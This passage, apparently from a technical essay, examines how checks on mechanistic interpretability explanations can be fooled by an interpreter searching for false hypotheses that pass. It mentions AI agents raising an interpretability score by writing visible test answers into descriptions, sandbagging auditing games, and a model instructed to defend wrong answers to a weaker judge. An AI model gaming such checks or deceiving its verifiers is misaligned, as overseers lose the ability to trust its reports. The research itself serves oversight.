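A later paper, *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026), shows how an adversary can search more efficiently. It studies models that simulate how a system responds to interventions, such as fixing one variable and watching the others. Like the algorithm from Khanzadeh and colleagues, Eslami's adversary looks for experiments on which the remaining candidate models disagree, and it chooses the one on which they disagree most. In a small simulation with eight candidates, this identified the right one after an average of 1.50 experiments, compared with 2.24 when experiments were chosen at random.

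The advantage depends on experiments that divide the candidates fairly evenly. If every experiment eliminates half of the remaining candidates, 20 experiments are enough to narrow a million down to one, but if each eliminates only one candidate, it could take 999,999. An interpreter looking for false hypotheses that are hard to expose would presumably prefer ones that experiments can eliminate only one at a time.

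Eslami proves that surviving all the permitted experiments shows only that the model matches the system on those experiments, up to differences the permitted statistical tests can't detect. If the true model isn't among the candidates, the procedure selects the one with the smallest worst-case error. The proposal hasn't been tried on explanations of neural networks, and it doesn't address how to combine incompatible graphs.

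### When a true explanation fails

An adversary who is too strong can make a mostly correct explanation fail. Suppose an explanation describes a network's main mechanism correctly but leaves out a minor shortcut. Scrubbing lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% in half the groups of inputs and raises it from 85% to 90% in the other half, so average accuracy stays at 90%. If an adversary forbids swaps in the second half, accuracy there stays at 85% and the average falls to (90 + 85) / 2 = 87.5%. If shuffled labels give 50% accuracy, loss recovered falls from 100% to about 94%, and the explanation fails a 95% pass mark.

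Hypotheses that start with lower scores fare even worse. The adversary can always forbid every swap, which restores the intact network and its score of 100%. This would move the score of Redwood Research's hypothesis about the parenthesis classifier from 72% to 100%, even though the hypothesis was a sincere attempt that got a good deal right. A checker could ignore additions that bring the score closer to 100%, but the adversary could still restore only the harmful components.

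Additions like these can be true and still make the result less accurate. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues say they don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. In their example of pairs of primes, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and so doubles the original estimate. But all known corrections together multiply the estimate by only about 1.32. The original estimate was therefore about 24% too low, and this one valid correction makes it about 52% too high.

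For causal scrubbing, this suggests letting the interpreter respond to each addition with further detail. An interpreter who had left out the shortcut could add it and have the new hypothesis tested. But the exchange might go on for a long time, and the explanation would grow with every round. It could eventually become so detailed that it allowed few swaps.

Random interference causes a similar problem. Bushnaq and colleagues describe networks in which many inactive circuits each add a little noise to the output. If 10,000 circuits each add or subtract 0.001 at random, most of the noise cancels, and the total is typically about 0.1. But an adversary who removes every circuit with a negative contribution can raise the total to about 5. This would make the inactive circuits look important, although the network hardly uses them.

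To solve this, the researchers made the adversary apply the same choice to a whole batch of texts. Noise that pushes the output up on one text will push it down on another, so a choice that does damage on all of them probably reflects a real mistake in the explanation. Choosing one representative for each group limits a causal scrubbing adversary in a similar way, but the table above shows that a good explanation can still fail. Eslami also recommends setting some experiments aside for a final test, since an adversary can overfit to the data just as an interpreter can.

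A severe worst case may also have an innocent explanation. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the circuit for completing years did worst when the prompt contained a late year, such as one ending in 94, and the replacement activations came from a prompt with a year ending in 01. Only five two-digit endings are later than 94, but almost all are later than 01, so the correct predictions for the two prompts are very different. The researchers noted that one could have expected the poor result without any hidden mechanism.

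Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to know how strong the adversary should be, but they suggest that an explanation needs to withstand only the changes people might realistically make to the network when studying or editing it. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model and can tolerate a few unexpected results. It is less reassuring if the interpreter may have chosen a hypothesis because its flaws appear only under changes the checker was unlikely to try.

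### Ruling out every addition at once

For small networks, a proof can replace the adversary's search. Hadad and colleagues show how adding a component can break a working circuit, using a logical network that combines six components by XOR. The network's output and its first component both always equal the second input, so a circuit containing only the first component reproduces the output. The next two components both equal the first input, so they cancel each other. Adding one of them to the circuit breaks it, and then adding the other repairs it.

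They prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, so a circuit that passes will still pass whatever components anyone adds. The circuit must match the full network on every input in a chosen region. It must also keep matching when the omitted components take any values they could have on that region or a larger one, including mixtures of values from different inputs. In the example, the two canceling components could then take different values, so the circuit with only one component would fail immediately. Only circuits containing the first five components would pass, and the sixth would be optional because it is always zero.

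Requiring the circuit to withstand such mixtures is a stronger form of separate sampling that uses a proof instead of random draws. Finding one circuit that withstands every permitted replacement took 90 minutes on average for small color photographs, even longer than finding circuits that withstand small changes to the image.

The guarantee covers only additions of whole components. A causal scrubbing hypothesis also specifies what each component represents. In the XOR example, the adversary exposed the mistake by adding a feature to a component already in the hypothesis.

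## Trying the checks on networks whose workings are known

Proofs cover only small networks and certain kinds of mistake, so a checker usually has to measure how often its test goes wrong by experimenting on a network whose mechanism is already known. The checker applies the same test and pass mark it uses for real submissions to true and false hypotheses about that network, then counts how many false ones it accepts and how many true ones it rejects.

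Both rates affect what a pass means. Suppose a test accepts 90% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If half of all submissions are true, about 95% of those that pass are true. If only one submission in a hundred is true, the figure drops to about 15%. The trial also has to be fairly large. If a test accepts none of 100 false hypotheses, we can be 95% confident only that its false acceptance rate is below about 3%. Getting that limit below 1% takes about 300 false hypotheses, all of them rejected.

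Researchers can get a network with a known mechanism by writing the computation by hand, compiling a program into the network's weights, or training a network to follow a given circuit. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained the third way and reports that they are about as realistic as ordinary networks of the same size. But each carries out only one algorithm, unlike a language model, which does many things at once.

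### Twenty-four ways to add four digits

Scheurer and colleagues tested causal scrubbing itself on a hand-written graph that adds four random digits. They scrubbed 24 orderings of the digits with 10,000 resamples each and measured the mean squared error, which was 0 for the correct order and 68.2 for shuffled labels. Every change to the order raised the loss, except for harmlessly swapping the two digits in the first addition, and worse hypotheses raised it more.

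Swapping just two digits in the hypothesis shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the network starts by adding the first two digits, but the hypothesis has it adding the first and third. For the list 3, 5, 2, 7, scrubbing may then take the first sum from the list 4, 8, 1, 0, because 4 + 1 = 3 + 2. That sum is 12 instead of 8, so the answer is 21 instead of 17, a squared error of 16. Averaged over all lists, this swap alone gives a loss of about 25, a little over a third of the way to the baseline, so the hypothesis would still pass at a lenient mark of 60%.

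With a pass mark close to 100%, causal scrubbing would presumably have accepted the two harmless orders and rejected the 22 wrong ones. But the same post contains two other false hypotheses, the XOR and sum examples, and both scored 100%, so they would have passed.

The 22 hypotheses came from a mechanical list of permutations, and the network they described made no mistakes, which rules out cancellation. Scheurer and colleagues built the other two to show that cancellation could happen. Causal scrubbing therefore doesn't have a single false acceptance rate, because any rate also depends on how the hypotheses were produced.

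### Thirty metrics on ten simulated systems

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader trial in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, though it did not include causal scrubbing. They collected ten systems with accepted explanations, including a gas of 128 particles, a population of predators and prey, an early microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a sorting program. They then introduced known faults into each explanation or system, for example by reversing a rule or replacing XOR with OR, and checked which of more than 30 metrics detected them.

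The most reliable check was their own causal abstraction error. It sets a variable in the explanation to some value, forces the matching part of the system into a matching state, and measures how far apart the two results are. In its full form, it also tests faithfulness by disturbing the parts that the explanation leaves out to confirm that they have no effect. Causal scrubbing similarly resamples unimportant activations.

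To measure statistical power, the researchers computed each score 100 times on valid and invalid explanations and tested whether the two sets of scores differed. For all but two systems, power was close to 100% within 30 interventions.

The gas needed more interventions because its simulated measurements vary a lot from run to run, so a wrong law is harder to distinguish from noise.

The other exception was a small artificial system with a hidden XOR leak. According to the explanation, x determines m and m determines the output y. In fact y = m OR (a XOR b), where a and b are bits that the explanation leaves out. In normal operation a XOR b is 0, so y equals m, which matches the explanation. Metrics without faithfulness testing never change a or b, so they missed the leak however many interventions they made. Setting both bits at random makes a XOR b equal 1 half the time, which changes the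 output whenever m is 0. If m is 0 half the time, a quarter of these tests reveal the leak, and ten tests will all miss it about 6% of the time.

Causal scrubbing could easily miss this leak. Both bits feed y, so by default the algorithm draws them from the same input, and on any ordinary input they cancel. Drawing them separately would help if the bits vary across the dataset. If they are always 0, resampling cannot reveal the leak, because it uses only values that occur in the dataset.

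A false explanation of another artificial system would definitely pass causal scrubbing. The system computes m = 2x and then adds 3. In the false explanation, it computes m = 3x, then multiplies m by two thirds and adds 3, which gives the same output. Causal abstraction error detected the wrong intermediate value. Causal scrubbing can't, because 2x and 3x sort the inputs into the same groups and so permit the same swaps. Good results for causal abstraction error therefore don't show that causal scrubbing works.

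The number of interventions needed, given above as 30, also depends on how often the error shows up. In a separate experiment, Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the items in a list, and tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This happened less often in longer lists, so the number of interventions needed rose in proportion. Thirty interventions have only a 26% chance of exposing an error that shows up in one test out of 100.

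For most of the ten systems, the explanation also leaves nothing out, so faithfulness testing had no omitted parts to test, whereas hypotheses about language models usually treat most of the network as unimportant. And telling a hundred scores for a valid explanation from a hundred for a broken one is easier than judging one hypothesis against a fixed threshold, as a checker has to do. The researchers propose thresholds (at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for an invalid one), but they chose them after seeing the scores on the same benchmark.

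Faithfulness testing with a strict threshold could also reject a true hypothesis. In one artificial system, disturbing the omitted variables sometimes pushed the system into states it never reaches by itself. This raised the valid explanation's error and made it harder to tell from the invalid one.

### A false pathway in a pretrained model

Simulated systems differ greatly from language models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added 24 units to each of four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each unit has a threshold slightly above the highest value its input reaches on the benchmark prompts, so it stays at zero on all of them and the model's answers don't change. But an intervention that pushes activations beyond their usual range can trigger the units, which can then produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model never normally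 uses.

The edit gives every result a correct label, which is usually missing. If an intervention succeeds with the pathway on and fails with it off, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen labelled more than 900,000 interventions this way, on tasks of choosing "is" or "are" and "he" or "she". They tested activation patching and distributed alignment search, which looks for directions to swap between inputs. They cite causal scrubbing but didn't test it.

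They also propose a detector called hidden-pathway contribution. After an intervention, it reruns the model with every later neuron held within the range seen in ordinary runs that gave the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. If most of the preference disappears, the answer depended on abnormal activity.

How well this works depends on how the pathway is built. In three of the four designs, the pathway drives individual neurons outside their normal range. With these designs, given one wrong-mechanism success and one genuine success, the detector scored the wrong one higher 82% to 100% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the fourth design, the pathway is spread over 128 neurons that each stay within their normal range, so only their combination is unusual. With this design, the detector scored the wrong one higher only 39% to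 70% of the time on the three larger models.

With a fixed threshold, the difference is even starker. The table shows the percentage of wrong-mechanism successes that the detector flagged.

| Model | "He" or "she", neurons out of range | "He" or "she", neurons in range | "Is" or "are", neurons out of range | "Is" or "are", neurons in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90.1% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 1.5% |
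| Pythia-1.4B | 93.2% | 2.6% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 94.0% | 0.3% | 89.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 0.7% |

A version of the detector that compares whole activity patterns with ordinary ones did better on the fourth design in several cases, but it was still close to guessing on the pronoun task in GPT-2 and Qwen.

False alarms are harder to count because nobody knows the correct labels for an unedited model. In the unedited models, the detector flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions, which would be its false alarm rate if all of those successes were genuine. It also flagged about 30% of successes on the verb task in unedited Qwen when the researchers excluded the main directions from the search. Liu and Chen describe these as candidates for natural cases of the same problem, which seems right.

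Earlier metrics, which measure how far the altered activation lies from ordinary ones at the point of intervention, did worse. In every model on the pronoun task, two of them ranked successes that came through the wrong mechanism as more normal than genuine ones.

### Planted errors and errors chosen to pass

Software testers have long used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a tester plants 100 bugs in a program, and the tests find 80 of them along with 40 real bugs. If the tests also find 80% of real bugs, there were 50 real bugs and 10 remain. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that this assumes planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones, and asks how anyone could ensure that for a neural network. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that no earlier work had systematically examined whether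 artificial faults in such networks resemble real ones.

The table above shows how much can depend on this assumption. With the same detector and models, a checker who planted only the three designs that push neurons out of range would conclude that the detector misses 6% to 20% of false successes, while one who planted only the fourth would conclude that it misses at least 97%.

Honest mistakes might resemble planted ones closely enough for the estimate to be useful. The estimate doesn't apply to an optimising interpreter, because a search that discards every failure will end up with errors the check misses, even if they are very rare among planted ones. Suppose one false hypothesis in 200 passes a particular check because of a real weakness in the check, not by luck. A trial with randomly planted errors would give a false acceptance rate of about 0.5%. An interpreter that can run the check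 in private needs about 200 attempts to find such a hypothesis, and every false hypothesis it then submits will pass.

Liu and Chen give some evidence that searches find weaknesses without being directed to them. They ran distributed alignment search on the edited models, training it only to produce the expected answer. On the pronoun task, with the three designs that push neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mostly on the planted pathway. The effect was weaker for verbs, where the model's own signal is strong, and in GPT-2 the search made little use of the pathway for them.

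They also tried training against a check, penalising the search in GPT-2 for causing abnormal activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, this cut the planted pathway's share of successes from almost 100% to under 5% for those three designs, and the search still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. This is encouraging because optimising against the check led the search to the genuine mechanism. But when they kept the search away from the genuine signal, the penalty only made it succeed less often, and at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathway. An interpreter that can't find the true explanation of a network is in much the same position.

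*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* provides the closest evidence on tests based on resampling. It used ten of the InterpBench models, keeping a circuit and resampling everything else. Unlike full causal scrubbing, this doesn't test claims about what each component represents. The researchers made false circuits of the same size as the known circuit by replacing anything from one component to three quarters of it. In 0.7% to 16.3% of the pairs of false circuits they compared, depending on the model, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. Some false circuits also scored better than the known one.

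They also searched for circuits automatically. On nine of the ten models, the circuits from one search method matched the model's answers more often, on average, than the known circuit of the same size. On one model, the search's circuits averaged 100% agreement and the known circuit 97.8%. The method returned at least 25 different circuits for each model, so nearly all of them differ from the known one, although many probably overlap with it heavily and may describe much the same mechanism. Still, ranking circuits by agreement would usually have placed the known circuit below those the search found.

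### A harder trial

A better trial would measure the check on false hypotheses that somebody selected for passing it. It could run as follows.

1. The organisers choose networks with known mechanisms and decide in advance what counts as false. A workable rule is that the hypothesis wrongly predicts the effect of some intervention that a referee can carry out. In the sum example, changing the last number would settle it. Hypotheses must also permit a minimum number of swaps, so that nobody can win with an empty one.
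2. A search team receives the network, its true mechanism, the checker's program and a fixed computing budget. It looks for false hypotheses that pass and submits the best ones.
3. Another team submits true hypotheses of similar length and complexity.
4. The checker receives both sets in random order, without knowing their source, and tests them on fresh inputs.
5. The referee counts the false hypotheses that the checker accepted and the true ones that it rejected. The teams then repeat the exercise with larger search budgets.

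Researchers have run or proposed similar contests on other problems. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team built models that deliberately underperform and chose the tasks to defeat a blue team of evaluators. The blue team had to identify every such model without flagging any of the others, by criteria that included numerical thresholds. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) randomly assigns a model to write either a faithful proof or a convincing proof of a wrong answer, and scores a verifier on telling them apart. In the deceptive role, the model is given the correct answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. Giving the search team the true mechanism serves the same purpose.

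Instructing a model to deceive is a weaker test of a checker than letting it search for deceptions that work. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, or 6.1%. When Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%. A difference of six could easily be chance. According to the paper, these rates don't estimate how often a prover who adapts to the verifier would succeed. An interpreter that had practised against the checker thousands of times might succeed far more often.

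In the harder trial, the percentage of false hypotheses accepted would be a poor measure of how many weaknesses the check has, because a search team that discovers one trick can submit 300 versions of it. It would be more informative to report how much computing the team used before its first false hypothesis passed, and how that changed after the checker fixed the weakness. Each new round should use different networks and preferably different people, or the checker will only learn to recognise the old tricks.

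A search that finds no false hypothesis that passes is evidence only about searches of similar skill and size. Suppose one candidate hypothesis in 10,000 is false and passes. A team that can try 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding one, while an interpreter that can try 100,000 is almost certain to. AI agents have already raised an interpretability score by putting the answers to visible tests into the descriptions they wrote. The search team should therefore include AI systems at least as capable as the interpreter, with at least as much computing power.

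## Whether a pass can be accepted without trusting the interpreter

A proof checker doesn't need this kind of trial. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so its false acceptance rate is zero, barring bugs in Lean. Even if an AI system wrote a trillion faulty proofs, Lean would reject them all, so the system couldn't select one that passed.

Redwood Research might have hoped for the same from causal scrubbing, but gave two reasons why it doesn't work.

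Explanations of networks are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before, whereas a proof that 8,633 isn't prime stays valid whatever anyone discovers later. A causal scrubbing hypothesis treats everything it doesn't mention as unrelated, so its score may change if somebody later points out a relationship it left out.

This matters more because leaving things out can make the network look better, as it did in the hash game. If omissions could only make the network look worse, the scrubbed loss would be an upper limit on the real loss, and a checker could safely accept a good score from anyone.

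The second reason is Redwood Research's conjecture that checking explanations in a way that rejects every false one is "probably NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as a large family of search problems with no known fast general method. Redwood offered no proof, but an example shows why the conjecture is plausible. Suppose part of a network stays at zero unless the input is the solution to a hard puzzle. The hypothesis that this part never does anything is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a checker that always judged such hypotheses correctly would also determine which puzzles have solutions.

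The example doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns all possible inputs, whereas causal scrubbing tests an average over a dataset. NP-hardness also describes the worst cases, so most honest explanations might still be easy to check. But an interpreter looking for false explanations that pass has a reason to seek out the hard cases.

Mathematics has a similar difficulty, since no program can decide every mathematical statement. Lean avoids it by requiring the author to supply a proof, and rejects any theorem without a valid one, even if the theorem is true. Checking explanations without trusting the interpreter would presumably require something similar, so the interpreter would need to supply more than a hypothesis and a score.

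### Turning an explanation into a proof

One option is to make the interpreter prove that the network performs at least as well as the explanation implies. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a change to the usual ablation. Causal scrubbing gives the unexplained parts of a network random values, whereas the proofs assume the values that hurt performance most.

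In the earlier sum example, where the network's answer is always 2 too high, replacing the last number at random leaves the average loss at 2, so the false hypothesis that this number is irrelevant passes. With the worst replacement for each list, the error is 4 when the last number is −1 and 2 when it is 1, which averages 3. The worst-case loss can never be lower than the network's real loss, because the original value is always one of the options. The interpreter has therefore proved that the real loss is at most 3, which is weaker than the exact figure of 2 that a correct explanation would give.

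Trying every option on every input would take longer than running the network, so the interpretation has to reduce the work. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong interpretation may therefore produce a number too low to be useful, but the true accuracy will still be at least that high. Even if an interpreter searched through millions of such programs and submitted the one with the highest number, the checker could still rely on it.

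Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The 16.8 million possible lists are few enough to check all of them for comparison.

The interpretation reduces this number. Take the list 5, 20, 9, 3. Its largest number is 20, and the model answers from the last position, which holds 3. A model of this type is provably right on this list if it is right on all the related lists that contain only 20, 3 and 5, or only 20, 3 and 9. Faster proofs avoid checking these lists by bounding parts of the model separately.

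| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Bound parts separately, allowing for how they vary together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without allowing for how they vary together | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

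The last column is the number of values one would have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully. Running the model on every list leaves 1.1 billion values, one score for each of 64 answers on each of 16.8 million lists, because this method uses no understanding of the model. The second proof takes about four million times less computation, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is faster still, but its guarantee is much lower. Even 34.9% is informative, since always answering 63 would be right on only 6% of lists.

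The last two rows show what happens when a proof leaves out a relationship. In the earlier example of a network computing sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an interpreter could pass by mentioning only the first term. A proof based on that explanation would have to let the other two terms vary separately between −1 and 1, so the output could be off by as much as 2 and the bound would be worthless. To get a good bound, the interpreter would have to add that the other two terms always cancel, which would disclose the inhibitory component.

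A good bound doesn't certify the explanation, because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound and explains nothing, much like a hypothesis under which everything matters. *Compact Proofs* therefore considers the proof's length as well as the bound's tightness, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses length to measure an explanation's simplicity and tightness to measure its accuracy. A short, tight proof is good evidence that its author has found real structure in the network. But the accompanying verbal description could still be wrong, so the checker should rely only on what the proof uses. The checker still has to choose the inputs and the metric.

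### Why the proofs haven't reached large models

Gross and colleagues studied networks with one layer and no multilayer perceptrons. Their proofs cover every possible input to the task, while the proofs by Hadad and colleagues for image models cover only small regions around chosen images. The main obstacle to proofs for larger networks is the unexplained part of the network, which resembles random noise. Most of this noise cancels in a real network, but a proof that doesn't explain why must allow for all the errors adding up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial.

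Choosing the worst swap for each input had the same drawback, since worst-case reasoning treats honest noise as if an adversary had arranged it.

Later work has made some progress. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had learned group operations and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. But people still had to write each proof by hand. The 2026 paper shows how one could in principle generate such proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that represents a network's activations at many layers with a single set of features.

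The proof goes through the network layer by layer. At each layer, the limit on the total error is the previous limit multiplied by the most the layer can magnify a difference, plus any new error the layer introduces. If each layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the limit after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. This proof couldn't rule out a large error even if the actual error were tiny.

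Much of the new error comes from features that interact inside a neuron, so the researchers tried to describe each neuron with a single dominant feature. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature initially accounted for about 30% of the signal at a neuron. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 80% but made reconstruction of the activations about 20% worse. With a milder penalty, keeping only each neuron's dominant feature in one layer preserved 63% of what the full set of features achieved there, compared with 10% without the penalty.

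These results are encouraging for the automation of proofs, but while the method gives informative bounds within a single multilayer perceptron, its bounds for the full model are still vacuous. Anyone who required a compact proof before accepting an explanation of a language model would today have to reject every explanation.

### Estimates that allow for missing arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case, as heuristic arguments aim to do. Christiano and colleagues (2022) want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that would combine people's arguments. It would treat errors as unrelated until someone gave a reason to think otherwise, so noise would no longer ruin the result.

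Such a program could also help with rare failures. It would take about 2²⁵⁶ random samples, an impossible number, to tell a failure that happens once in 2²⁵⁶ inputs from one that happens once in 2⁵¹². An estimator that used the network's structure might distinguish them quickly.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimates should behave like averages, so that a constant keeps its value and the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates. It should respect proofs. Its estimates shouldn't change when irrelevant arguments are added or when relevant ones are repeated or reordered. It should presume that two quantities are independent until an argument connects them.

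Simple candidates fail, such as taking the midpoint of whatever range people can prove. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four possible combinations must hold, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The midpoint method gives each combination a probability of ½, for a total of 2.

Another candidate assumes that all parts of a calculation are independent of one another. The 2022 paper's example is a small logic circuit whose final gate outputs 1 when two earlier gates differ. Each of those gates is 1 with probability 3/8, so the estimate is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input. A third candidate lets people point out correlations like this one, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. The researchers knew of no estimator with all six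 properties.

Cherry-picked arguments are another problem. The researchers want an estimator that stays close to the right answer once someone has given a good argument for it, even if an adversary adds misleading ones. But an adversary can mislead using only valid arguments. Suppose an estimator starts with the correct estimate of 0 for the sum of 100 numbers, half of them 1 and half −1. If an interpreter proves the values of the fifty positive numbers and doesn't mention the others, a reasonable estimator will move to 50. The paper acknowledges that people who search for misleading arguments "will usually be able to succeed".

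Someone could restore the right answer by proving the values of the other fifty numbers. This is the same remedy as letting an adversary refine a causal scrubbing hypothesis, and it also depends on the adversary finding what the interpreter left out. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 follow-up by Christiano and colleagues provides a program that a checker could run on a language model.

### Debate between two AI systems

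Debate rewards an AI system for finding what another system has left out. One system defends a claim by dividing it into smaller ones, the other attacks it, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. Ideally, the person judging does not need to understand the whole argument.

The main difficulty is that a dishonest debater can divide an easy question into impossible ones. Suppose the debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both sides that the claim is false. The debater then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but the opponent can't say which without factoring the number. An interpreter could do the same by spreading an explanation over thousands of claims about components, one of which has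 a flaw nobody can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by changing the opponent's task. The opponent, now an estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim for further debate and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. If it is wrong, it loses points.

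A prover gains very little by hiding a flaw that neither side can locate. In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. If the prover doesn't know where the factors are either, it will usually pick a range without any, so the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does this again in the next round, the error falls to about one point.

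The paper proves two guarantees, which depend on the number of rounds, d, and on a measure of the argument's fragility, ρ.

- **Completeness.** An honest prover with a suitable argument gets an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however the estimator behaves.
- **Soundness.** Against any prover, some estimator can keep the average score down to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin.

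With three rounds and ρ = 2, the first figure is 1/16, or 0.0625. A prover that is right on only 80% of questions can score at most 0.05 plus the margin. If the margin is small enough, a checker can tell from the scores whether training has produced an accurate prover.

An argument is suitable if the honest prover can answer every smaller question that comes up and small doubts about the answers create only small doubts about the conclusion. If each answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, overturning the conclusion requires discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4.

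Explanations of networks are often more fragile than this. If an explanation depends on ten claims being true and each has a 1% chance of being false, the whole could have a 10% chance of being false, so ρ is 10. With three rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed score would then be only 1/10,000. The estimator would have to tell honest provers from dishonest ones by a much smaller margin, and its computation grows with the inverse square of that margin. The computation also grows with the number of claims at each step, q, by a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two claims and over ten billion for ten. The paper describes the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but this is realistic only if each step divides the argument into very few parts.

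Claims that something is irrelevant are especially difficult to defend. The circuit for completing names in GPT-2 leaves out 118 heads, which form 2¹¹⁸ possible groups. A prover that defended the claim that no group matters by repeatedly halving the set of groups would need 118 rounds, and its guaranteed score would be about 10⁻³⁶. The prover would need a shorter argument that rules out many groups at once, such as the proofs that Hadad and colleagues developed for small networks.

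The soundness guarantee holds even when the argument is unsuitable, so a dishonest prover still can't expect a high score. But an honest prover may lose, which means the protocol rejects true explanations for which nobody can find a robust argument, much as Lean rejects true theorems that come without a proof.

With debate, the checker no longer has to trust the interpreter, but still has to assume that training produces a strong enough estimator, that the two systems really compete, and that people judge the final claims correctly. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so even if provers answer 95% of them correctly, a checker with one important explanation to judge can't tell whether that one is among the other 5%.

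An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined this kind of fragility. Three of the current authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version has the corrected theorem. Proofs that a protocol is safe need checking too, preferably by a program like Lean.

### When honest explanations fail

All of these approaches reject some true explanations, and so does causal scrubbing when the pass mark is close to 100%. OpenAI's November 2025 paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* suggests how common this might be. The researchers trained small models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has only 12 nodes and nine connections. These models should be among the most likely language models to have explanations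 that pass a strict test.

They still did not meet causal scrubbing's standard. To test whether values with the same meaning were interchangeable, the researchers allowed each node only two values, one high and one low. This often worked, but not for every task. The test itself may have caused some failures, because certain nodes have three meaningful levels, such as outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

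The researchers made the test much easier by using average values, instead of resampled ones, for nodes that are irrelevant under the explanation. They argue that an unusual average should harm performance much more often than it helps. This defence is reasonable for people checking their own work, but less convincing if the interpreter may have searched for the exceptions. The researchers themselves write that full confidence will take some variant of causal scrubbing.

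Yet at least one of these explanations was clearly useful, because it correctly predicted a surprising mistake, even though a strict checker would have rejected it. The researchers found that a model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They inferred that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake both in its complete form and when reduced to the isolated circuit, and even ordinary models of similar ability made it.

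Shlegeris's doubts about explaining realistic networks faithfully are compatible with the successes on small ones that Lawrence Chan, another causal scrubbing author, has cited. Chan also worked on *Compact Proofs*, which gives good bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer model, but even for this small model, the bounds from the fastest proofs fell well short of the true accuracy because the interpretation wasn't completely faithful. OpenAI's sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so building networks to be easier to explain isn't practical for the largest models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most to safety.

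Every network might have a faithful explanation that researchers just haven't found. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues discusses a "no-coincidence principle", according to which every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. But such an explanation of a large network might be far too long for anyone to find or check.

A test that rejects everything never accepts a false explanation, but it can't verify a true one. Suppose a test rejects every false explanation and also 999 out of 1,000 true ones. A pass would be conclusive, but a failure would be almost no evidence that an explanation was false. If a checker received 100 true explanations, there would be about a 90% chance that all of them failed. A checker who needs an answer would be tempted to make exceptions for explanations that seem nearly right. Judging which failures are harmless requires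 understanding the network, and the interpreter may be the only one who does.

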